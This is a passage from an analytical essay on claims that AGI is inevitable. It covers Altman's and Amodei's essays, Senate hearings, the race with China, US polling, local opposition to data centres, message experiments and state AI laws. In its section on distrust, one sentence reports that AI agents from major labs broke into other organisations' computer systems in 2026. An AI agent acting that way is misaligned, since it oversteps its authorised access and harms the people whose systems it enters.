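The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used, replied that Kurzweil had mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for endless growth. The two are hard to tell apart early on because an S-curve slows only slightly at first. In the standard equation, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached, so a technology at 10 percent of its ceiling still grows at 90 percent of its original rate. Ordinary measurement errors could easily hide such a small slowdown. But Modis had trouble finding the ceiling too. In 2005 he fitted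 an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population. Fisher and Severini report that the American figure has passed 92 percent.

AI has advanced quickly enough since 2005 to make Kurzweil's date of 2029 look much more reasonable, but that is weak evidence for a law covering all of history. The historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 after studying how fast coal output doubled, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

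The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made a more cautious version of the argument in 2009. He said a radical transformation of humanity depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible, and he thought both likely but not certain. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he relied on surveys of experts rather than Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments to conclude that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of the century.

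Fisher and Severini suspect that these surveys reintroduced the idea of the singularity. Only 31 percent of the people invited to the main survey replied, and about two-thirds of those who did came from conferences that its organisers had run, so many probably took AGI seriously already. The results give some support to this suspicion. People at a conference on AGI gave 2040 as their median date for an even chance of human-level AI, while respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. But a ten-year difference does not show that the forecast was based on faith, and the most-cited researchers also expected human-level AI by mid-century.

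### Certain, or only likely

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to remake society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, think this is certain. Weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is likely, which is a forecast rather than a claim of inevitability.

They argue that certainty about AGI requires three assumptions that nobody can prove: that intelligence is possible outside biology and people could recognise it, that long-run patterns of history will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. If each assumption independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 73 percent. This is a good objection to certainty, but a weaker objection to the view that AGI is likely, because AGI doesn't require endless exponential growth, only enough progress for engineers to build it.

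### What Altman and Amodei wrote

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay in 2021 called "Moore's Law for Everything". Fisher and Severini place him among the strong transformationalists, and say he promised a future as "unimaginably great" as it is "unstoppable". But Altman described only the coming changes as unstoppable. He said the future could be great if people planned for them and shared the wealth.

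In autumn 2024, Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, each published an essay about the world that advanced AI might bring. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the essays and finds that both present AGI as historically inevitable and the companies building it as indispensable, although the companies compete and the essays differ greatly in style.

Barkett's criticism of Altman is mostly fair. In "The Intelligence Age" (23 September 2024), Altman listed the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age as if another had to follow. He reduced decades of research to three words, "deep learning worked". Barkett wrongly calls that a passive construction, but he is right that it leaves out the people who chose to pay for the work. Altman also wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away or take longer, but that he was confident of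 getting there.

Altman wrote that the path to the new age was "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett takes the word "path" to imply that the destination is already there, but he says little about the rest of the phrase, where Altman lists things that people have to supply. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes Altman's warning that without enough infrastructure, AI would be scarce, countries would fight wars over it and it would mostly serve the rich. He proposed building more chips and power stations. That left people a choice about how widely to share AI, but his proposal also suited a company that needed computing power. The technology writer M. G. Siegler wondered in *An AI Call to Arms* whether Altman had written the essay to help close a round of funding. OpenAI announced $6.6 billion of new investment nine days later.

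Barkett is less fair to Amodei. His main evidence that Amodei presents the future as inevitable is a passage at the end of *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), which says that simple moral intuitions lead towards democracy and the rule of law, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". That passage is about politics, not the arrival of AGI. Barkett also says Amodei projects democratic values as "eternal". Amodei did write of an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of democracy's position at the end of the Cold War, but he presented it as the optimistic result of a strategy he said would be very difficult to carry out. Elsewhere in the essay he says the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

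Barkett overlooks better evidence near the start of the essay. Amodei says that the basic development of AI, with many of its benefits, "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)", because powerful market forces drive it. He then says that the risks are not predetermined and that people's actions can greatly change how likely they are, which is why he talks mostly about risks. He also writes of "when (or if)" powerful AI will arrive, and in 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer.

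Amodei therefore claimed that AI in general was inevitable, barring disaster, but left its date and many of its consequences open. He also said that regulation or misplaced fear had substantially reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight. He thought people eventually adopt most technologies when each person can choose, and that the ones truly held back tend to depend on collective political decisions. On that reasoning, governments could hold back AI as well. His account leaves out the costs and weak demand that did much to stop American reactors and supersonic airliners.

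Barkett's method makes his conclusion hard to disprove. He treats an author's admission of risk as a device for seeming reasonable, but an author who admitted no risk would look even more like a prophet. He does propose testing whether an admission narrows the claims that follow it. Amodei partly passes this test, since he lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of experiments and the laws of physics, and rejects the idea that AI would transform the world in seconds or days. Barkett acknowledges that two essays cannot show how readers responded. The essays are also weak evidence for his larger claim that the companies' position pushes their leaders to write this way, since Amodei published second and could have been answering Altman.

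Altman later went further, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing can turn back after crossing a black hole's event horizon, so the phrase recalls Vinge's 1983 comparison. Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office. He still left room for individual choice, predicting in *Three Observations* (2025) that "agency, willfulness, and determination" would be extremely valuable, though he meant in adapting to AGI rather than in deciding whether to have it. Fortune reports that by July 2026 he was telling people he had begun to think about what would come after superintelligence. Amodei, by contrast, called for a slower pace that year.

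### Warning of a catastrophe that people can stop

Vinge feared the event he called unavoidable because he thought it could cause human extinction. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, expressed a similar fear more recently in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He warned of grave dangers from a technology he thought almost impossible to contain, but insisted that people had to find a way to do so.

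Other people predict a catastrophe because they want to prevent it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, argues that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity and that governments should build an "off switch" to halt its development. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare a text by MIRI with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI already does. They find determinism in all three and call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic".

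Calling MIRI and DAIR fatalistic is a stretch, because their forecasts are conditional. MIRI says that disaster will follow unless governments act, and DAIR says that AI will deepen inequality unless people resist. A fatalist would see no reason to propose an off switch. Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing when they argue that these texts offer few choices. MIRI presents a global halt as the only way out, which makes smaller measures look pointless.

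They also say that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark regard AGI as unavoidable. Bostrom's two conditions count against this reading of his view. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 asking every AI laboratory to pause training its most powerful systems for at least six months. He would have had little reason to ask for a pause if he thought nobody could stop AGI.

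### Six hearings in the Senate

Senators discussed that proposal a few months later. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI, which a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped short passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses used often and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are defending American values by building it.

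In September 2023 William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." He said that researchers had published the algorithms and that anyone could send the software around the world at the press of a button. This was true of the AI that existed then, but it does not show that anybody would build AGI. Dally dismissed uncontrollable AGI as science fiction at the same hearing. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, because the American government had begun restricting sales of the company's best chips to China the year before.

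Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, used the idea to dismiss a pause. At the July 2023 hearing, he said that some experts had asked for one, but "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with almost no rules. Two of that day's three witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the open letter.

Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to think that laws to slow AI, or to shape it in any meaningful way, would not happen. Blumenthal's remarks fit the claim about slowing AI, but the claim about shaping it does not fit the proposal he and Senator Josh Hawley made in September to require developers of advanced AI to obtain licences. The comparison to a gold rush without law enforcement is also an argument for regulation. In May, Altman had asked the subcommittee for an agency that could license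 the most powerful models. In these hearings, the sense that AI was coming made a halt seem unrealistic and rules seem urgent.

Blumenthal may also have been predicting how companies would behave rather than stating a view about technology. If so, he was right, because no leading company adopted the six-month pause. But a senator who chairs hearings on AI has more influence than most people over whether such a prediction comes true.

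Leach writes that the logic of inevitability had "a direct impact" on how senators saw their role. A study of themes cannot prove this. It can show that witnesses and senators talked alike, but they may have read the same newspapers, or senators may have chosen arguments that suited what they already wanted. The timing also raises doubts about her claim. At the first hearing, in May, Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, four months before Dally used the image. Leach also does not compare these senators with others who heard different witnesses. She counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but she also counts 21 witnesses, and ten of 21 would be slightly less than half.

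Her best evidence is that Blumenthal himself gave his expectation as a reason for not pursuing a pause. Even so, it would be hard to show that Congress would otherwise have ordered one. Senators also faced industry lobbying, the popularity of the new products and their own disagreements about what to do.

### Three newspapers

The senators could easily have met the idea in the press. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester paper by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, examines coverage of AI in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The coverage was more critical than the common view that journalists simply hype AI would suggest. The paper reports that the newspapers described struggles for power among governments, companies, experts and citizens, and often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

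The coverage shared a belief in "open-ended technological inevitability", with journalists treating the impact of AI as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. Amodei made a similar distinction between development and risk in his essay. A reader could come away thinking that people should argue about who controls AI, and never consider whether to build it.

Magalhães says journalists served the interests of large technology companies by writing this way, and should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. That is a judgement about what newspapers should print, and the study covers only one newspaper in each country and does not measure what readers believed. *AI as “Unstoppable” and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech* (Tacheva, Appedu and Wright, 2025) examines more than 1,200 pieces of digital content and also describes this language as widespread, but that does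 not show that the language persuades anyone.

### The race with China

AI companies often say that their technology cannot be stopped and also that strict rules would stall it. Leach calls this a contradiction. People usually reconcile the two claims with the race argument, which is that American law could stop American companies, but China would then build AGI first. Dally told the senators to protect the American lead, and Senator Chris Coons worried that China was designing AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the government to "act decisively to retain global leadership" in AI.

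Amodei made a version of the argument in his essay, proposing an "entente" in which democracies would secure their supply of chips, develop AI quickly and deny their adversaries chips and chipmaking machines. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to countries that joined them. He thought the alternative, powerful AI in the hands of authoritarian governments, was "too terrible to contemplate".

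One reply is that the rival may have a different goal. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe Chinese policy as part of a state plan for economic modernisation and social stability rather than a sprint to superintelligence. The evidence is mixed, since DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, gives AGI as its goal. But people have misjudged rivals before. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to building one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else kept working.

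A second objection is that the belief that AGI is inevitable helps to create the race to build it. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Each country would take the other's preparations as proof that AGI is coming. This is plausible, though competitors would have had commercial reasons to build better AI even if nobody had ever mentioned AGI.

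Danger also changes what a country gains by racing. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If both race, each gets 0, and if both hold back, each gets 4. If racing by either country also brings a 10 percent chance of a disaster that lowers both results by 100, each country's result falls by an average of 10 whenever at least one races.

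| Country A | Country B | A's result if AGI is safe | A's result with a 10% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Races | 0 | −10 |
| Holds back | Races | −10 | −20 |

In the example, if AGI is safe, country A does better by racing whatever country B does. If the risk of disaster is above 6 percent, A does better by holding back unless B races. Vinge assumed that even governments in deadly fear would carry on, but the two governments in the example would stop if each could be sure that the other had. This assumes that both countries see the same danger. A government that believed its own engineers could avoid the disaster would go back to racing.

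Countries that agree to restrict a technology have difficulty confirming that others are complying. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Their 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles worked better for many years, partly because each side let the other's inspectors in. Training the most advanced AI takes large data centres and specialised chips, which are easier to find than a laboratory growing germs, although software improvements keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result.

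Amodei's strategy also counts against the claim that nobody can restrain AI. He wants democracies to delay their adversaries by withholding chips, which would work only if governments can slow a determined competitor. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on machines made by a single Dutch company, ASML. But export controls delay a rival without giving it a reason to agree to stop, and some chips get past them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, although the United States had been restricting China's access to chips for more than two years.

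## Public opposition to AI since 2023

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, although more of them use it each year. They have also heard for years that nobody can stop it, and some critics think this message has helped turn people against the technology. Polls can show how far opinion has moved and what people object to, but they provide much less evidence about whether the claim of inevitability contributed to the shift.

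### What Americans tell pollsters

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026, by Fox News, CBS News, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC and The Economist. Across the polls, 55 to 77 percent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
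|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Pace at which the use of AI is moving | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What AI companies should do about the speed of research | 55% slow down or stop |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should slow or stop powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 77% slow down or stop |
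| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Pace at which AI technology is developing | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Pace at which AI is advancing | 71% too quickly |

Much of the spread among the five polls probably comes from their wording. CBS and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart, yet their results differed by 22 points. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", which makes caution sound temporary. CBS's question had no such condition, and 37 percent of its respondents preferred the current pace, compared with 14 percent of Quinnipiac's. The polls therefore can't show whether worry grew during the year.

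Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but in three of the four polls with results by party, most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast. Party loyalty probably affects some of these answers. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, with a Republican president promoting AI, confidence had fallen to 44 percent among Democrats and risen to 56 percent among Republicans, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Overall confidence stayed at about 46 percent.

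Pollsters have to repeat the same question to find out whether opinion has changed, as the Pew Research Center has done since before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. More recent comparisons come from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and two surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* and *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*.

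| View | Pollster | Earlier results | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew | 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023) | 50% (June 2025) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
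| Opposed to new data centres in my area | Annenberg | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

Americans became much more wary of AI in the first months after ChatGPT appeared. Gallup found that their concern then eased slightly before returning to its 2023 level in 2026. Among people under 30, however, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac's figures are higher than Gallup's partly because Gallup also offers the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 percent chose.

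The sharpest recent change is a 12-point rise in opposition to local data centres over about four months. The share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country stayed about the same during that time (42 percent in spring and 39 percent in summer).

### Using it and resenting it

The Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, though it changed the wording of the question in between. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 51 percent had used AI to research something, up from 37 percent a year earlier. But in Annenberg's surveys, the share reporting at least some use in the past month fell from 67 percent in spring to 59 percent in summer.

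Many people who use AI are uneasy about it. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes an Ipsos poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI products made them nervous, and the same share expected to use AI more in future. The two groups add up to 126 percent of the sample, so at least 26 percent must have said both. A company that looked only at how many customers it had would therefore miss much of the discontent.

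Frequent users of AI are more hopeful about its effect on the country. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 percent of them expected a negative effect, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month. This may be because using AI reassures people, or because people who like AI use it more. But the two groups had similar views on data centres, which 60 percent of frequent users and 64 percent of non-users opposed.

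People in some other countries view AI more favorably. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), Kelley, Moessner and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found that the mix of excitement and worry varied by country. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of people in China and 77 percent in Thailand thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, while 39 percent in the United States did.

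People in these countries have also heard that AI is unstoppable, so the claim does not produce hostility everywhere. Reactions to unlabelled GM soya also varied, with most Americans tolerating it and many Europeans objecting. Countries also differ in their governments, job markets and experience of earlier technologies, and no survey has measured how often people in each country hear the claim.

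### Data centres

The largest new data centres need as much electricity as a city. Someone who objects to AI has little influence over what OpenAI builds next, but can ask the county at a public meeting to refuse a data centre's building permit.

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. In the second quarter the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI company 10a Labs, includes projects that may still go ahead.

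*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a stricter count by Relae that includes only cancellations. Relae found that community opposition ended 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments refused permission for seven of these and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae valued the lost investment at $64 billion.

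The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in early 2026, Fortune (2026) reports. By the end of June there were 843, with groups in every state except Hawaii. One petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures. In July, protests and lawsuits led Quality Technology Services to abandon its part in a plan for 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield in Virginia, according to S&P Global.

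Opposition is only one reason data centre projects are late. The research firm Sightline Climate predicted in February 2026 that at least 30 percent of the 140 data centres due to open that year would open late or not at all. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists shortages of power and grid equipment among the causes. Sightline knew of only nine cancelled projects at the time, according to *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026).

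The industry has meanwhile kept growing. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* reports that data centre capacity under construction in the main North American markets reached a record 7,481 megawatts in the first half of 2026, almost 25 percent more than a year before. Customers had already leased about 80 percent of it. Opponents have kept data centres out of particular places but have not reduced the total, and a company that loses one site can often look for another.

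### Protests, strikes and classrooms

Activists held 142 demonstrations against data centres in 42 states in July 2026, according to a Reuters count cited in *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In September, hundreds of people protested outside a G20 event in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where Sam Altman was telling the American commerce secretary that AI would need much more infrastructure. A student complained of polluted air and water. A graduate of the local university said the hundreds of jobs developers promised would last only until construction ended.

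*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes protests in India, Britain and France, and American students booing graduation speakers who mentioned AI. A few opponents have damaged property. Activists threw balloons filled with acid at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and others vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

Workers have had some success through bargaining. American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Their new contract let studios use AI but barred them from requiring writers to use it or counting its output as a writer's work. The writers won a say in how studios used AI without having to settle whether its arrival was inevitable.

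Schools have found it harder to keep refusing AI. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and lifted the restriction four months later. The schools chancellor, David Banks, said students would work in a world where they needed to understand such tools. This expectation about the future helped reverse the ban, but the ban was also weak because students could still use ChatGPT on their phones. Parents and teachers may not share his confidence. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 64 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54 percent a year before.

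### The reasons people give

Job loss is among the most common worries. Quinnipiac found that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent in April 2025, though only 30 percent of employed people were worried about losing their own. Executives contributed to this fear. Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, though he and Altman have since softened their predictions.

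Some people worry more about electricity bills than about job losses. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent blackouts and 21 percent job losses. Quinnipiac gave opponents of local data centres three possible reasons and let them choose more than one; 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise.

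Many people also distrust the companies. Only 27 percent told Gallup they trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. People had a new reason for distrust in 2026, when AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems. But these incidents cannot be the main reason people think AI is moving too fast, because Fox News had already found a majority who thought so in January. In February, 63 percent did, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*.

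Some people would dislike the future that AI companies hope for even if nothing went wrong. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses a survey of about 2,000 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research. Sixty-five percent opposed a world without work, and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Fifty-eight percent said they would push a button that stopped AI from advancing. That question was hypothetical, and people might answer differently if they had to give up a medical treatment or a tool they use every day. Still, the answers suggest that a humbler tone from the companies would not win everyone over, because many people object to what the companies are offering.

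### Whether the claim itself provokes people

Pollsters seldom ask people whether being told they had no choice about AI is a reason they oppose it, so nobody knows how many would say yes. Some critics do object to the claim that AI is inevitable. An article in Transforming Society calls for "overcoming the inevitability narrative" and asks whether opponents should turn from regulation to direct action. Teslo thinks it is unfair for companies to impose such an important technology on people who have had no say in it.

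Calling AI inevitable does not seem to have had a large effect on the rise in opposition in 2026. Annenberg found that views of AI in general did not worsen. Executives call AI in general inevitable, so those views should have worsened too if the claim had caused the rise. The claim also changed little between March and July, while many more towns learned that a developer wanted to build nearby.

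The claim that AI is inevitable may still affect what people choose to oppose. Laurin and colleagues found that people resist harder when they see a chance of success, so someone who only complains about AI in general might fight a data centre, since residents of other towns have won such fights. A simpler explanation is that a data centre can raise its neighbours' bills and disturb their sleep.

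Relae found that transparency, or the lack of it, is among the things that matter to communities facing a data centre, which hints at a backlash. As at Wyhl, the complaint is about how officials and companies make decisions rather than what they predict.

Luccioni and LaCroix suspect that opposition to AI can also reinforce the claim that it is inevitable. They argue that protesters who treat "AI" as a single unstoppable force repeat the companies' story, and that warning that AI could destroy civilisation promotes the idea that it is powerful and inevitable. This may apply to a poster of a killer robot, but it applies much less to residents who ask how much water a particular building will use. The paper does not measure whether alarm made anyone think AI more certain.

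### Experiments on messages about AI

No published experiment appears to have compared a message saying AI is inevitable with an otherwise identical message saying it is not. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes experiments on 7,867 American adults in three waves, but the messages were about bias in AI. Several other experiments come closer to making that comparison.

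*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, March 2026) tested political messages on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician, and a control group read nothing. In the optimistic version, the politician said AI and automation would create jobs and promised to promote them. In the pessimistic version, the politician said they would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

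All participants were then asked whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign. The table shows how each statement changed those shares.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
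| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The messages moved people's views on policy in the expected directions, but two of the three made people less willing to act. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but this is too broad, because the pessimistic message had no clear effect on mobilisation. The effects were also small, and the differences in policy views had disappeared when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. About 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did.

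The balanced statement reduced willingness to sign even though it described the future as uncertain, so a sense of inevitability is unlikely to be the reason. Some readers may instead have felt they could leave the matter to others, because all three politicians promised to act.

In another pair of experiments, described in ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, researchers in Munich and Vienna asked 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States to imagine a future in which AI either destroyed more jobs than it created or created more than it destroyed. Those who imagined the loss of jobs trusted democracy less and were less willing to take part in politics concerning AI. The researchers sensibly suggest telling people that democratic choices can still shape the outcome, but they did not test this.

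In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) tested the effect of claiming that a flaw in AI is inevitable. They asked Americans with management experience whether a company should use AI for hiring or lending. Those who first read an article arguing that nobody could fully remove bias from AI were less willing to recommend it, by 0.28 standard deviations, and thought lawsuits more likely. A second article, which argued that biased software might still be fairer than biased people, had the opposite effect. Telling managers that a harm is unavoidable can discourage adoption, but this is little evidence of how they would respond to being told that the technology itself is unavoidable.

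*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment in a national survey in which people who read about AI as a Pandora's box supported it less than people who read about it as social progress. The Pandora's box image resembles a claim of inevitability because nobody can close the box again, but it also implies that something terrible is inside. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that good news about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation among 2,142 Americans.

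In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. They found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while warnings about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find such a catastrophe too remote from their own lives. A good response to a message in a survey does not guarantee that people will act on it.

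A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could copy the 2012 speed-limit experiment, telling one group that AI will certainly transform their workplace, another that it probably will, and a third nothing. They could then compare how many people in each group sign a petition and how many enroll in training.

### Laws on AI

Most Americans want more regulation of AI but doubt that the federal government can do it properly. In Fox News polls cited by RealClearPolling, 39 percent were confident in 2023 that it could, and 36 percent were in 2026. Several states have gone ahead with regulation anyway. Their legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to McGuire's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Coming AI Backlash*.

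California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. Several leading AI companies have kept their headquarters in California, so a government can evidently impose duties on them without driving them out. But the law does not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

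New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It shows that states can build on one another's rules, and that a company can't escape them simply by moving its offices out of California. The penalties are modest for the developers it covers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

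Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will also require annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so. Under the other two laws, the public depends largely on what companies disclose about themselves. Audits could make it harder for companies to ignore their published safety plans, but nobody yet knows how well auditors will judge models that companies replace every few months.

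Opponents of state AI regulation have tried to block it through the federal government. A measure in a 2025 budget bill would have kept states from regulating AI for years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. President Trump ordered the Justice Department that December to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of them. Opponents would have little reason to fight these laws if they expected them to have no effect. But supporters of a single national standard argue that fifty sets of rules could burden companies without making anyone safer. Their campaign therefore shows that states can burden companies, but not that states can control the technology.

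The most ambitious proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban AI far more capable than people, ban systems with certain traits that lead towards it, and pause advanced AI development. Less than a year earlier, Sanders had taken for granted that AI would transform society. In the hearings that Leach studied, Senator Blumenthal had dismissed even a pause as unrealistic.

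The bill has not become law, so it shows only that some politicians now think a halt is worth proposing. An American ban would not bind developers in China, and in September Trump rejected calls for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins". No state law can show whether governments could agree on a ban and enforce it together.

Governments have so far been more willing to halt construction than to halt research. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first American state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year. Thailand has also paused construction, according to Luccioni and LaCroix, although its people are enthusiastic about AI. By July, lawmakers in 14 other American states had considered bills to ban or delay construction, but six of those bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another.

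## How companies and safety advocates talk about AGI timelines

How soon people expect AGI largely determines how urgent a halt to AI research seems to them. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, given as a date or as probabilities for different dates. Forecasters who expect AGI within a few years have good reason to say so, because governments and workers would need time to prepare. But people who hear the forecast may respond by investing in AI, racing a rival to build AGI, giving up their opposition or strengthening it.

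### What a short timeline can set off

Even warnings have helped bring money and talent into AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has argued for two decades that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind win funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he knew what had influenced that decision, though he was also partly teasing a critic.

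A forecast can also strengthen the race argument. "AI 2027", published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, is a scenario in which a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence can end in human extinction. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times the following month that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI that seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. He had surely heard the race argument before, but he still worried about losing the race after reading a scenario meant to make readers afraid of it.

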